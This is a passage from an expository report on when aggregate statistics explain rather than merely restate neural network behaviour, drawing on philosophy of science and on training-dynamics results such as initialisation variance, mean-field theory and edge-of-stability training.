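Some philosophers held that an explanation and a prediction have the same logical form, but later critics found predictions that explain nothing. Craver (2006), in *When Mechanistic Models Explain*, points out that a model of a rooster's daily rhythm reliably predicts the sunrise without explaining it. The philosopher Gervais describes a similar worry about mathematical models of the mind, that models that are good at predicting future states merely describe those states.

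### What would have happened otherwise

According to James Woodward (1997), an explanation shows how the thing explained would change if conditions changed, and so answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Woodward (2000) adds that explanatory relations are those one could in principle use for manipulation and control. Nobody needs to be able to carry out the manipulation, as long as the relation correctly describes what would happen if somebody did. On this account, the rooster's crow does not explain the sunrise, because silencing the rooster would not change the sunrise.

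Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers and U stands for unknown errors. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, three more litres should make the plant 6 centimetres taller. The formula explains the height if changes in water and fertiliser, within some limits, have the effects it predicts. It can do this even though it is far from a law of nature and would fail for a flooded plant.

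This account can accommodate aggregate statistics, since it doesn't require the conditions to be small or to describe single parts. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate its scope and limits with an example in which Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law helps explain why the balloon popped, because it describes how the volume would have differed had she heated the gas less. But if somebody asks why gases expand when heated, the law only replaces a verbal description of the expansion with a mathematical one, and the explanation must come from how the molecules behave.

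Siegel and Craver call an explanation etiological if it cites earlier causes and constitutive if it describes how the parts work now. This distinction removes much of the apparent disagreement about AI. If a researcher raises the average activation of a network's neurons at step 5,000 and the network learns to add earlier than it otherwise would, the average is part of an etiological explanation of the timing. It does not necessarily explain how the trained network turns 123 + 456 into 579.

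### Models that describe and models that explain

Craver calls a model phenomenal if it reproduces what a system does but leaves the inside a black box. A good example is Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off, with wavelengths λ in units of a ten-billionth of a metre:

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

Balmer's formula for hydrogen's visible lines gives a wavelength of about 6,562 ångströms for n = 3, which is the red line, and 4,861 for n = 4, which is a blue-green one. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits these colours and no others. Craver's main historical case is the nerve impulse. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. Electrical features of many kinds of neurons can be derived from these equations, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain the impulse.

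The two men may have been too modest, and Craver accepts that history cannot settle the matter. He argues from usefulness instead. A phenomenal model answers some what-if questions, since it gives an output for each input. A model of the mechanism also shows why those relations hold, and therefore when they would change or break down. Craver compares a phenomenal model to what chimpanzees understood in an experiment by Daniel Povinelli. The chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor, and three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing so when Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap on top and made it harmless. They seemed to have learned a rule about sticks and peanuts without learning what the trap did.

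Craver also requires an explanation to describe the mechanism that actually produces the behaviour, not just one that could. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, but they don't explain how most people do it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the corresponding distinction for neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

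Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model explains a behaviour, rather than redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism. They call this requirement model-to-mechanism mapping. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, reads them as also claiming that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes. Siegel and Craver reject that reading. They argue that a model must give some information about the mechanism, and that it can do so by describing the mechanism's organisation while leaving out the individual parts.

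On this milder reading, the requirement does not exclude averages. Many transformers compute the mean and spread of the activations at each position in the text and use them to rescale those activations, so these statistics correspond to something the network does. The average of all the model's weights usually doesn't, because no operation in the network computes or uses it.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe what a mechanism can add. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck to it. One could discover that the label had changed the answer without knowing why. Researchers then found neurons that respond to both images and written words, which made this mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

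Some philosophers reject the requirement even for psychology and neuroscience. Weiskopf (2011) argues in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* that models of abilities such as recognising objects can be good explanations even though they don't describe a mechanism's components. The disagreement is partly about which question such models answer. Siegel and Craver grant that a model of perception can explain why somebody saw a green circle, but deny that it explains why the visual system follows the model.

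### Minimal models

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice proposed a more radical alternative in 2014. They discuss a simulated fluid in which identical particles jump between the points of a grid and collide by a few simple rules. Averaged over many particles, the flow has the same large-scale pattern as water in a pipe. No water molecule moves on a grid, so the model's parts don't correspond to the water's parts in the way Kaplan and Craver demand. Batterman and Rice think the model still explains the water's flow, because physicists can show that the large-scale pattern doesn't depend on the details in which the two systems differ.

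*Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) argues that at least one explanation in neuroscience works like this and doesn't fit the mechanists' framework. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) likewise uses minimal models to defend a distinct kind of computational explanation in neuroscience.

The hard part of explaining a behaviour statistically is showing that the details don't matter. A researcher who averages over a million neurons and gets a smooth curve has left the details out, but she hasn't yet shown that other details would have led to the same behaviour. Until she does, her average may only describe the behaviour without explaining it, as Balmer's formula did for the spectral lines of hydrogen.

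*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) takes a weaker meaning of "minimal model" from the philosophy of economics. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves if fewer than perhaps a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Segregated areas form. The model shows that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but not how any real city became segregated. Similarly, an average that could produce a behaviour in a simplified network is only a possible explanation of that behaviour in a real network until somebody finds that it operates there.

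### The restatement argument

With these accounts in hand, one can put the suspicion about aggregate statistics into the form of an argument:

1. Researchers compute the statistic from the same internal states that fix the behaviour.
2. A quantity computed from those states adds no further fact.
3. An explanation must add a further fact.
4. So the statistic does not explain the behaviour.

Premise 1 is true of many statistics but not all. A model's weights and its activations on a given input fix its output (or its probabilities for each output), and an average over them is computed from the same states. But a statistic from early in training is computed from states that later steps will overwrite, and an average over other inputs is computed from different activations. The argument is strongest for test scores, because researchers compute them from the outputs themselves, so they summarise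 the behaviour in question.

Premise 2 is correct if it means that a complete list of the states determines the statistic. For example, anyone who knows every molecule's speed can calculate the average squared speed. But the list contains only the current speeds, not the fact that doubling the average squared speed at constant volume would double the pressure. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that explanatory power lies in general laws and never in a concept by itself, and the same holds for statistics. A true generalisation about what depends on the average can add a great deal to the list, although the average alone adds nothing.

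Premise 3 is true if it means only that an explanation must offer something other than the fact it explains, but it is far too strong if it means that an explanation must offer something a complete description of the system would leave out. No explanation from inside the system could meet that second requirement. It would rule out mechanisms as well as averages, since "this head passes the carried digit to that neuron" also follows from the weights, the activations and the network's design.

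So the argument does not seem to be valid. Premise 2 is plausible only if "further" means additional to the states, and premise 3 only if it means additional to the behaviour. The statistic can be contained in the states and still be a different fact from the behaviour, just as the average squared speed of the molecules in a vessel is a different fact from the pressure on its walls.

Particular statistics can still restate a behaviour rather than explain it. The pressure on a wall is the average force per unit area, so attributing a high pressure to the high average force of the impacts on each square centimetre only restates it. The average squared speed of the molecules does explain the pressure, although it is an average over the same gas. Similarly, the average score that a network's last layer gives to the correct answer is very nearly the behaviour itself, unlike an average over the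 weights.

Stating a different fact from the behaviour is also not enough to explain it. The sum of the exclusive-or network's two output weights is a different fact from the network's ability, but it can't explain that ability, because swapping the two weights destroys the ability and leaves the sum unchanged. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about brevity. A zip file is shorter than the original data, but it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the data better.

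### When detail hides the reason

Several philosophers have argued that a coarse explanation can be better than a detailed one. In an example that Hilary Putnam published in 1975, a board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A rigid cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide fits through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is longer than an inch. One could in principle deduce the same result from the position and velocity of every atom. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it would obscure the relevant fact that any rigid peg and board of these shapes and sizes would give the same result.

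Putnam's peg supports coarse explanation, but not explanation by averages. The peg's shape depends on how its atoms are arranged, so it can't be inferred from their average position. Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) gives a more relevant example, in which a fox eats a rabbit. One explanation is that the rabbit passed close to a particular fox at a particular time. Another is that there were many foxes.

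Suppose there are 100 foxes and each has an independent 3% chance of catching the rabbit during the season. The chance that some fox catches it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Removing the fox that caught it would leave that chance at about 95%, while reducing the number of foxes to 10 would lower it to about 26%. Explaining why the rabbit died at that spot requires facts about the individual fox. But the number of foxes, which is a statistic over the population, is more informative about why the rabbit was eaten at all.

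Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit describe how such a statistic can be relevant without competing with the individual causes. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule breaks the first bond in the glass, but the temperature, an average over molecules, made it almost certain that some molecule would. They say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, as a computer program ensures a result that the circuits produce. This also answers the objection, familiar from Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, that the average is causally irrelevant because the parts already cause the result.

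These examples show more clearly that coarse explanations can be legitimate than that they are superior. Franklin-Hall (2016) observes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's account easily counts high-level factors as relevant, since one can intervene on them. The early versions of the account don't show that high-level explanations are ever better, because a detailed description can answer at least as many what-if questions. An advocate of averages needs a further standard, such as that an explanation should leave out whatever makes no difference.

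### Explanations that are really statistical

Marc Lange argued in 2013 that some explanations, which he called "really statistical", cite no causes. His main examples are cases of regression to the mean. For instance, people who do best on one test tend, as a group, to do worse on the next.

Suppose 400 students take two tests of equal difficulty. Half have an ability of 60 and half an ability of 80. On each test, luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. The table shows the typical result.

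| Score on the first test | Students | Their average ability | Their average on the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 200 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

On the second test, the best group's average drops from 90 to 80 and the worst group's rises from 50 to 60, although no student's ability has changed and the overall spread of scores is the same. The best group drops because it consists of students who were lucky the first time, and their luck doesn't carry over. A teacher who overlooked this might credit her scolding for the rise and blame her praise for the drop. Each student's second score has its own causes, such as a bad night's sleep, but a list of these causes wouldn't show that the drop was to be expected whatever they were.

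One could object that this explanation also restates the behaviour. Ability accounts for half of the variation in scores here, so a group 20 points above the mean will on average be 10 points above it next time. "Scores on the two tests correlate imperfectly" and "the top group falls back" are two descriptions of that one pattern. The objection has some force against someone who cites only the correlation, but less against someone who measures the contribution of luck separately, for example by testing one student many times. We can make that measurement without selecting a top group, and we can use it to answer a what-if question, since the top group would not have fallen back without luck.

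This matters whenever people select on noisy results. Someone who picks the ten best of a hundred training runs and repeats them with new seeds should expect worse scores, even if the method stays the same.

### Is natural selection a cause or a statistic?

The closest precedent for the dispute about neural networks comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists explain changes in a population by natural selection, in which fitter types spread, and by drift, in which the proportions of types change by chance. Many describe these as forces acting on the population. In 2002, Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew argued that the causes are the births, struggles and deaths of individual organisms, and that selection and drift explain changes through the population's statistical structure rather than as forces. They contrasted a falling feather, which gravity and wind each act on, with a sample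 of coins, which may contain more heads than expected without any force of chance having acted on it.

Suppose a population has 500 organisms of type A, each with a 60% chance of surviving the winter, and 500 of type B, each with a 40% chance. The expected numbers of survivors are 300 and 200, so type A's share should rise from 50% to 60%. Type A's fitness, 0.6, summarises what can happen to its members, but on the statistical view it does not cause the rise.

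Taylor reports that Elliott Sober thought fitness unable to explain certain outcomes, even if it causes them, because such explanations would cite a dormitive virtue, as when someone says opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. "Type A survived better because it was better at surviving" has the same form. According to Taylor, Larry Shapiro and Sober later argued that a disposition may cause its effects even if it doesn't explain them.

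Causalists, who consider selection and drift to be causes, rely largely on evidence from interventions. In 2005, Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber cited an experiment from the 1950s by Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky, who founded some populations of fruit flies with 20 flies and others with about 4,000. After more than a year, the populations with few founders differed more from one another genetically. The experimenters had changed the size of the population, which is a property of the population as a whole, and the outcome had changed with it. By Woodward's standard, population size is therefore a cause of how far populations diverge.

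If n organisms each survive with probability p, the share that survives typically differs from p by √(p(1 − p)/n). That is about 2 percentage points for 500 organisms of type A and about 22 for five organisms.

Walsh later replied that such quantities depend on how one draws the boundaries of a population. Dividing the 500 organisms into 100 groups of five raises the typical deviation within a group from 2 points to 22, even though nothing in any organism's life has changed. He concluded that a quantity that changes with how the organisms are grouped is a poor candidate for a cause. This is a good objection to statistics whose boundaries are arbitrary, which can include averages over neurons, since they may change when one rotates the coordinates. It is weaker against the fly experiment, because putting 20 flies in a cage changes which flies can mate with each other, while redrawing a line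 around 20 flies among 4,000 does not.

Even Walsh, Lewens and Ariew think that population statistics explain. The two sides disagree about whether the statistics explain in the way causes do, which is a separate question from whether they restate what they are meant to explain.

### Five tests

A proposed statistical explanation of an AI system's behaviour can be judged by the following five tests, which are drawn from the accounts above. None of those accounts contains all five, and the combination is this report's own.

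- Independence: can one measure the statistic without measuring the behaviour? This adapts Hempel and Oppenheim's rule about verification. An average over weights passes. A test score fails as an explanation of success on that test.
- Intervention: does changing the statistic change the behaviour? This is Woodward's requirement. Aggregates pose a special difficulty, because one can raise an average by raising every neuron's activation a little or one neuron's a lot. If the two changes have different effects on the behaviour, something other than the average is responsible.
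- Range: does the statistic indicate what would happen under other conditions, such as a higher learning rate or longer sums? The formula for the plant's height passes within limits. So does a phenomenal model, but Craver would expect it to give out sooner than a model of the mechanism.
- Transfer: does the relation hold in new systems, such as another architecture or a new seed? Batterman and Rice's simulated fluid is valuable because the same flow occurs in many fluids.
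- Control: does the statistic differ from what a random or untrained system gives? Regression to the mean shows why one should ask, since chance alone can produce a pattern that looks like an achievement. If an untrained network has the same average and cannot add, the average doesn't explain why the trained one can.

The tests don't have equal weight. A statistic that fails independence is a restatement, even if it passes the other tests. One that fails control can't explain what distinguishes the trained system from the untrained one. One that fails intervention can't provide a causal explanation, though it might still predict well or belong to an explanation of Lange's kind. Range and transfer are matters of degree. Woodward allows that a generalisation can explain even if it holds only in a limited domain and has exceptions, so a relation that holds in only one family of models may still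 explain something about that family.

Passing all five tests doesn't make a statistic a mechanism either. Suppose the average activation in the imagined addition model passes every test: researchers measure it without running any sums, lowering it in several different ways always removes the ability to add, and the same relation predicts when other networks learn to add but is absent from untrained ones. The researchers would have good reason to say that the ability depends on the average, but they still couldn't say how the network carries a digit from one column to the next.

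## Statistics over neurons and weights that predict how networks train

Some of the best evidence for explaining neural networks by averages comes from the start of training. A deep network may fail to learn anything because its starting weights are slightly too small or too large. Researchers can predict and repair this failure without examining individual weights, because it depends on the variance of the weights.

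### Starting weights and fading signals

Suppose every layer of a network has n neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that turns negative sums into zero. The biases start at zero, and the weights start as independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and has variance s/n. The average squared activation in a layer, q = (x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n, measures the strength of the signal there.

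A neuron in the next layer computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The weights are independent and average zero, so the variances of the products add up:

Var(y) = (s/n)(x₁² + … + xₙ²) = sq

Since y is as likely to be negative as positive, ReLU removes half of its average square. The expected mean squared activity of the next layer is therefore

q′ = (s/2)q

and L layers multiply the original value by (s/2)^L. The table shows the result for 50 layers.

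| s | Factor per layer | Factor after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | about 117 |

With s = 1, the outputs for two different pictures may be so close that rounding erases the difference. Setting s = 2 keeps the signal's expected strength the same at every depth.

He, Zhang and colleagues derived this rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). They also showed that the slopes used in training, which pass backwards through the same weights, follow a matching rule. An older rule amounted to s = 1 because its derivation ignored the effect of ReLU. A 30-layer network trained successfully under the new rule but stalled completely under the older one. A 22-layer network trained successfully under both, although its error began to fall earlier under the new rule. The calculation gives the amount of shrinkage, but experiments were needed to find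 how much shrinkage prevents training.

In *How to Start Training*, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved that, for any fixed input, the expected activity stays constant across layers at this variance and grows or shrinks exponentially with depth at any other variance. They then trained networks of different depths on images of handwritten digits and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 20% accuracy. The starting weights that kept the expected activity constant were also the ones that let training begin quickly. With suitable weights, a 100-layer network even started training faster than a 10-layer one.

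Two widely used software libraries accidentally provided a further test. Their version of the recommended normal distribution cut off values more than two standard deviations from the mean, which lowers the variance to about 77% of the intended value. Over 50 layers, that factor compounds to about two millionths (0.77^50), and Hanin and Rolnick found that the signal did decay catastrophically.

This statistic does well on the five tests. One can compute it before training begins, so it doesn't depend on the outcome. Changing it changes the outcome, and a uniform distribution works as well as a normal one with the same variance. This is good evidence that the variance is responsible, rather than some other feature of the weights. The formula also covers other depths and variances, and similar results hold for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image.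 The control test is usually a comparison with an untrained network, but here the question is why some untrained networks can learn and others can't.

The starting variance explains much less about what a network can do once it has learned. When He and colleagues trained a 14-layer image classifier under both rules, its error was 33.82% with the new rule and 33.90% with the old one. In the previous section's terms, the starting variance is part of an etiological explanation of why the network began to learn, but it doesn't explain how the trained network classifies images.

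### What a steady average can hide

The rule keeps the expected signal constant, but the signal in individual networks can be far from that average. In a layer with only two neurons, each neuron has a 50% chance of receiving a negative sum for any given input, so there is a 25% chance that both output zero and all later layers receive nothing. The chance that a signal passes through ten such layers is 0.75^10, or about 6%. The average over many random networks still stays constant, because the few networks in which the signal gets through have about 18 times the average activity.

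*Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) finds that deep, narrow ReLU networks collapse with high probability, even though the usual starting weights keep their mean activity from exploding or vanishing. The problem nearly disappears in wide networks. With ten neurons per layer, the chance that a given layer loses the signal is about one in a thousand.

Hanin and Rolnick found a second statistic that measures how unstable the signal is from layer to layer. It is the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths, 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …, and the expected variance of the signal across layers grows exponentially with it. To test it, they compared networks of equal depth with the following layer widths:

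- 30 and 10 in alternation
- 30 in the first half and 10 in the second
- 10 in the first half and 30 in the second
- 15 throughout
- 20 throughout

The first four designs have the same sum of reciprocals, since 1/30 + 1/10 = 1/15 + 1/15, and they learned at similar speeds early in training. The network with 20 neurons in every layer has a lower sum and learned faster. The three mixed designs also have an average width of 20, so the average would have wrongly predicted that they learn as fast as this network. The order of the layers made no difference, which makes early trainability aggregative in Wimsatt's sense, at least with respect to rearranging the layer widths.

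What one averages over also matters. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, distinguished variation caused by random weights from variation between inputs to one fixed network. They showed that in deep ReLU networks the total variance can stay constant while the variation between inputs decays. For example, a neuron with activation 3 for both of two pictures has the same mean square, 9, as a neuron with activations 0 and about 4.24, but only the second neuron distinguishes the pictures. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and spread over a group of inputs, removes the decay.

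The right variance also depends on other operations in the network, such as dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons at each training step. If dropout switches off half the neurons and doubles the activations of the rest, the mean squared activity doubles. The factor per layer is then s instead of s/2, so s = 2 makes the signal explode and s = 1 keeps it constant. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) likewise shows that injected noise makes signals explode under the standard rule. The rule therefore applies less widely, but its reasoning still holds, because it also gives the corrected value.

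### Populations of neurons

Once training begins, the weights are no longer independent and a single variance doesn't describe them. Physicists have a tool for many interacting parts, mean-field theory, in which each part responds to the population as a whole and not to each of the other parts separately. It works for networks with one very wide hidden layer, whose output one can write as an average over neurons:

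f(x) = (1/n) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ · x)

Here wᵢ stands for all the incoming weights of neuron i, wᵢ · x is the weighted sum of its inputs, and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. During training, how a neuron's weights change depends on their current values and on the network's errors. The other neurons affect it only through the output f, where each neuron's contribution is scaled by 1/n. Simon and colleagues explain that as n grows, one can track how the distribution of neurons changes instead of tracking each neuron.

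This is consistent with the earlier finding that a histogram of weights can't determine what a network computes, because a histogram of complete neurons also records which incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same neuron. In the exclusive-or network, exchanging the output weights of neurons A and B leaves the histogram of weights unchanged, but it changes the histogram of neurons by producing two new kinds of neuron. In a network with a single hidden layer, the histogram of neurons determines the function exactly.

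However, such a histogram can be enormous. If the input is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, each neuron has 3,072 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and the histogram has to record them all jointly. Mean-field theory therefore discards the neurons' labels but keeps the information about what each kind of neuron responds to. It is good evidence that the full distribution over neurons can explain a network's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a single average over them can.

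### Lazy and rich training

Very wide networks can learn in two quite different ways, depending on how strongly the last layer scales down the neurons' contributions.

Suppose the output has to change by 1, and each of n neurons changes its contribution by δ in the right direction. If the last layer divides the total by √n, the output changes by nδ/√n = √n δ, so each neuron's contribution needs to change by only 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 neurons. The network can learn the task while its internal activity stays close to its initial state, and researchers call this lazy training. If the last layer divides by n instead, the output changes by δ, so each contribution has to change by 1 regardless of n. In this rich regime, the neurons come to respond to new features of the data.

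Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the smaller network's neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved. Changing this one multiplier clearly affected how a network of ordinary, finite width learned.

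The lazy regime is the easier of the two to analyse because the network's output is nearly linear in its weights. Training therefore resembles ordinary regression, and researchers can predict the average error on new data quite accurately. But these predictions often overestimate how much data a real network needs, because a lazy network doesn't learn new features.

The theory has also helped developers choose learning rates, which they usually have to find by trial and error. This search is expensive for a large model. The best rate normally falls as networks get wider, but it stays nearly constant if developers adjust the scale of each layer's weights and updates so that the network would still learn features at infinite width. They can then find the rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory does not fully account for this success, since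 it describes the infinite-width limit and real networks are far from it.

### The order in which a simple network learns

A statistic can also predict when a new ability appears, at least in networks simple enough to solve mathematically. A deep linear network has no ReLU or other nonlinearity, so it can only compute a linear function of its input. But its weights still multiply one another, so training it is not a simple regression.

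Take the smallest case, with one weight a followed by another weight b. The data call for a product of c, so the loss is ½(c − ab)². If the weights start equal and training takes very small steps, the product p = ab changes at the rate

dp/dt = 2p(c − p)

A tiny p grows slowly at first because its rate of growth is proportional to p. Then it rises quickly and levels off at c. Starting from p₀, it reaches half its final value at time

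t = ln(c/p₀ − 1)/(2c)

With p₀ = 0.001, this takes about 1.0 units of time for c = 4 and about 3.5 for c = 1.

In a larger network, under suitable starting conditions, training splits into many independent problems of this kind. Each problem corresponds to a pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs in the training data, and c is the strength of that pattern. The network therefore learns the strongest pattern first, in a fairly abrupt step, and the weaker ones later. Simon and colleagues credit this result to Saxe and colleagues (2014), and report that many nonlinear networks also learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

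This comes closer than signal propagation to explaining an emergent ability by a statistic. One can compute each pattern's strength from the data before training, and changing that strength would change when the network learns the pattern. But the strength is a statistic over training examples rather than over the network's components. The sudden rise also depends on the weights multiplying each other, so the explanation needs both the statistic and the way the layers are connected.

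### Average outputs without any samples

Researchers normally find a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and taking the mean. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center try to replace this testing by using statistics inside the network to calculate the average from its weights. Their paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks like those described so far.

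The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the activations are distributed. It represents each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from one. The method can calculate exactly how multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants, but it has to approximate the effect of the nonlinear function.

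For example, if a neuron's weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its output after ReLU has mean 1/√(2π) (about 0.40), mean square ½ and variance about 0.34. The next layer combines these results with those of the other neurons, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the network's output.

In wide networks with random weights, the squared error of Wu and colleagues' method falls as 1/n^K, where n is the network's width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. They compared the method with sampling on networks 256 neurons wide, using the same amount of computation for both. The best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

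The cumulant method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. An event that occurs once in a million inputs will probably never turn up in a sample of 5,695. With the same amount of computation as that sample, the cumulant method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%.

These results support statistical explanation only with qualifications. With K = 2, the method describes a layer by 256 means and 32,896 variances and covariances, rather than by a single average. It also depends on the position of every weight, so shuffling the weights would change the result. Wu and colleagues call their approach mechanistic because it analyses how the weights transform the inputs.

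A set of statistics can also look nearly complete and still miss something that matters. Without two corrections, one of which treats a neuron's relation to itself separately from its relations to other neurons, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

The guarantees cover only untrained networks. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the approximation gets worse as the weights acquire structure, and they suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but nobody yet knows how to do this for a realistic model.

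### The edge of stability

A different statistic limits how training proceeds. The loss depends on the weights, and near any point one can describe its shape by how sharply it curves in each direction. Suppose that along one direction the loss is ½λx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x′ = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

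The error shrinks if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1. If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With a curvature λ of 20, for instance, the limit is η = 0.1. A learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the error by −0.8 at each step, which leaves about a tenth of it after ten steps, while a rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2 at each step, which makes it about six times larger after ten steps.

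When the loss has this simple shape in many directions, each direction follows its own equation, so the most sharply curved one determines whether training is stable. Researchers call its curvature the sharpness. This suggests that developers would need to keep the learning rate low enough for their network's sharpness, or training would fail.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small photographs and other data, computing each step from the whole training set. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise. When it reached 2/η, the weights began to swing back and forth, and the loss eventually jumped. But the sharpness then stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss kept falling over longer periods, with short-term ups and downs.

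Cohen and colleagues trained a network with a learning rate of η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off near 200. When they cut the learning rate to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off near 300. The learning rate therefore controls the level, and the formula 2/η gives it in advance. The same reasoning gives the level for gradient descent with momentum, where each step includes part of the previous one.

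The simple formula assumes fixed curvature, under which the swings would grow forever, so it doesn't explain why training doesn't diverge. Real curvature changes as the weights move, which can stop the swings from growing. For example, let the loss be ½yx², so that y is the curvature in the direction of x. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At y = 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1. Each step also lowers y by ηx²/2, which is 0.005 when x is 1 and 4.5 when x is 30. As the swings grow, y falls faster until it drops below 200, and then the swings shrink.

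According to Simon and colleagues, Damian and colleagues developed a general account of this self-correction in 2022, and later work closely predicts the path of the weights by averaging out the swings. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function that behaves this way and explained why its sharpness ends close to 2/η.

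It is harder to explain why the sharpness rises to the limit. When Cohen and colleagues used extremely small steps, the sharpness of one image classifier rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200, and they did not know why. Simon and colleagues report proofs of such a rise for deep linear networks, but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, claims to have found what forces training towards the limit. A step of length d lowers the loss by d²/η on account of the slope, and curvature r along the step adds back ½rd². The change in the loss is therefore −½d²(2/η − r), and adding up all the steps gives

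Σ dₖ²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K)

where L₀ is the loss at the start and L_K the loss after K steps. The right-hand side can't grow without limit, because the loss has a minimum. So if the squared step lengths keep adding up, the average of r, weighted by those lengths, has to approach 2/η. With η = 0.01 and a loss that falls from 2 to 0, the average curvature is 100 if the squared lengths add up to 0.04, and 199 if they add up to 4.

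The identity is exact, but Litman's conclusion that the curvature must reach 2/η holds only if the network keeps moving for long enough. A run with a small learning rate can settle after a short path, so the sum stays small and the curvature need not reach 2/η. The result also doesn't explain why networks keep moving or what in their design makes the curvature rise.

Most developers use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Cohen and colleagues report that the sharpness then does not level off at 2/η, although the learning rate and batch size still strongly influence it. The plateau at 2/η occurs when each step uses the full training set, which almost no developers do.

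### Sharpness and the function a network computes

Many researchers have hoped that sharpness would also explain generalisation, meaning good performance on new data. They reason that a network in a flat region of the loss can tolerate small changes to its weights, and so relies less on accidents of its training examples. But Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes.

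Two networks can differ in sharpness and still generalise identically. For example, a network with one hidden neuron, v · max(0, wx), gives the same outputs with w = v = 1 as with w = 10 and v = 0.1. Suppose its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Both versions fit the example perfectly, and their sharpness is v² + w², which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. They also make identical predictions on all new data, so the difference in sharpness has no effect on how they generalise.

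The difference does matter for training. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can remain near the first version but will move away from the second after a slight disturbance. The same number therefore helps explain stability but, at least in this simple form, explains generalisation poorly, because gradient descent acts on the weights while performance on new data depends only on the function the network computes.

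### Classes that collapse to their averages

By the end of training, a classifier's activity clusters around evenly spaced class means, which researchers call neural collapse. The means form an equilateral triangle when there are three classes and a regular tetrahedron when there are four.

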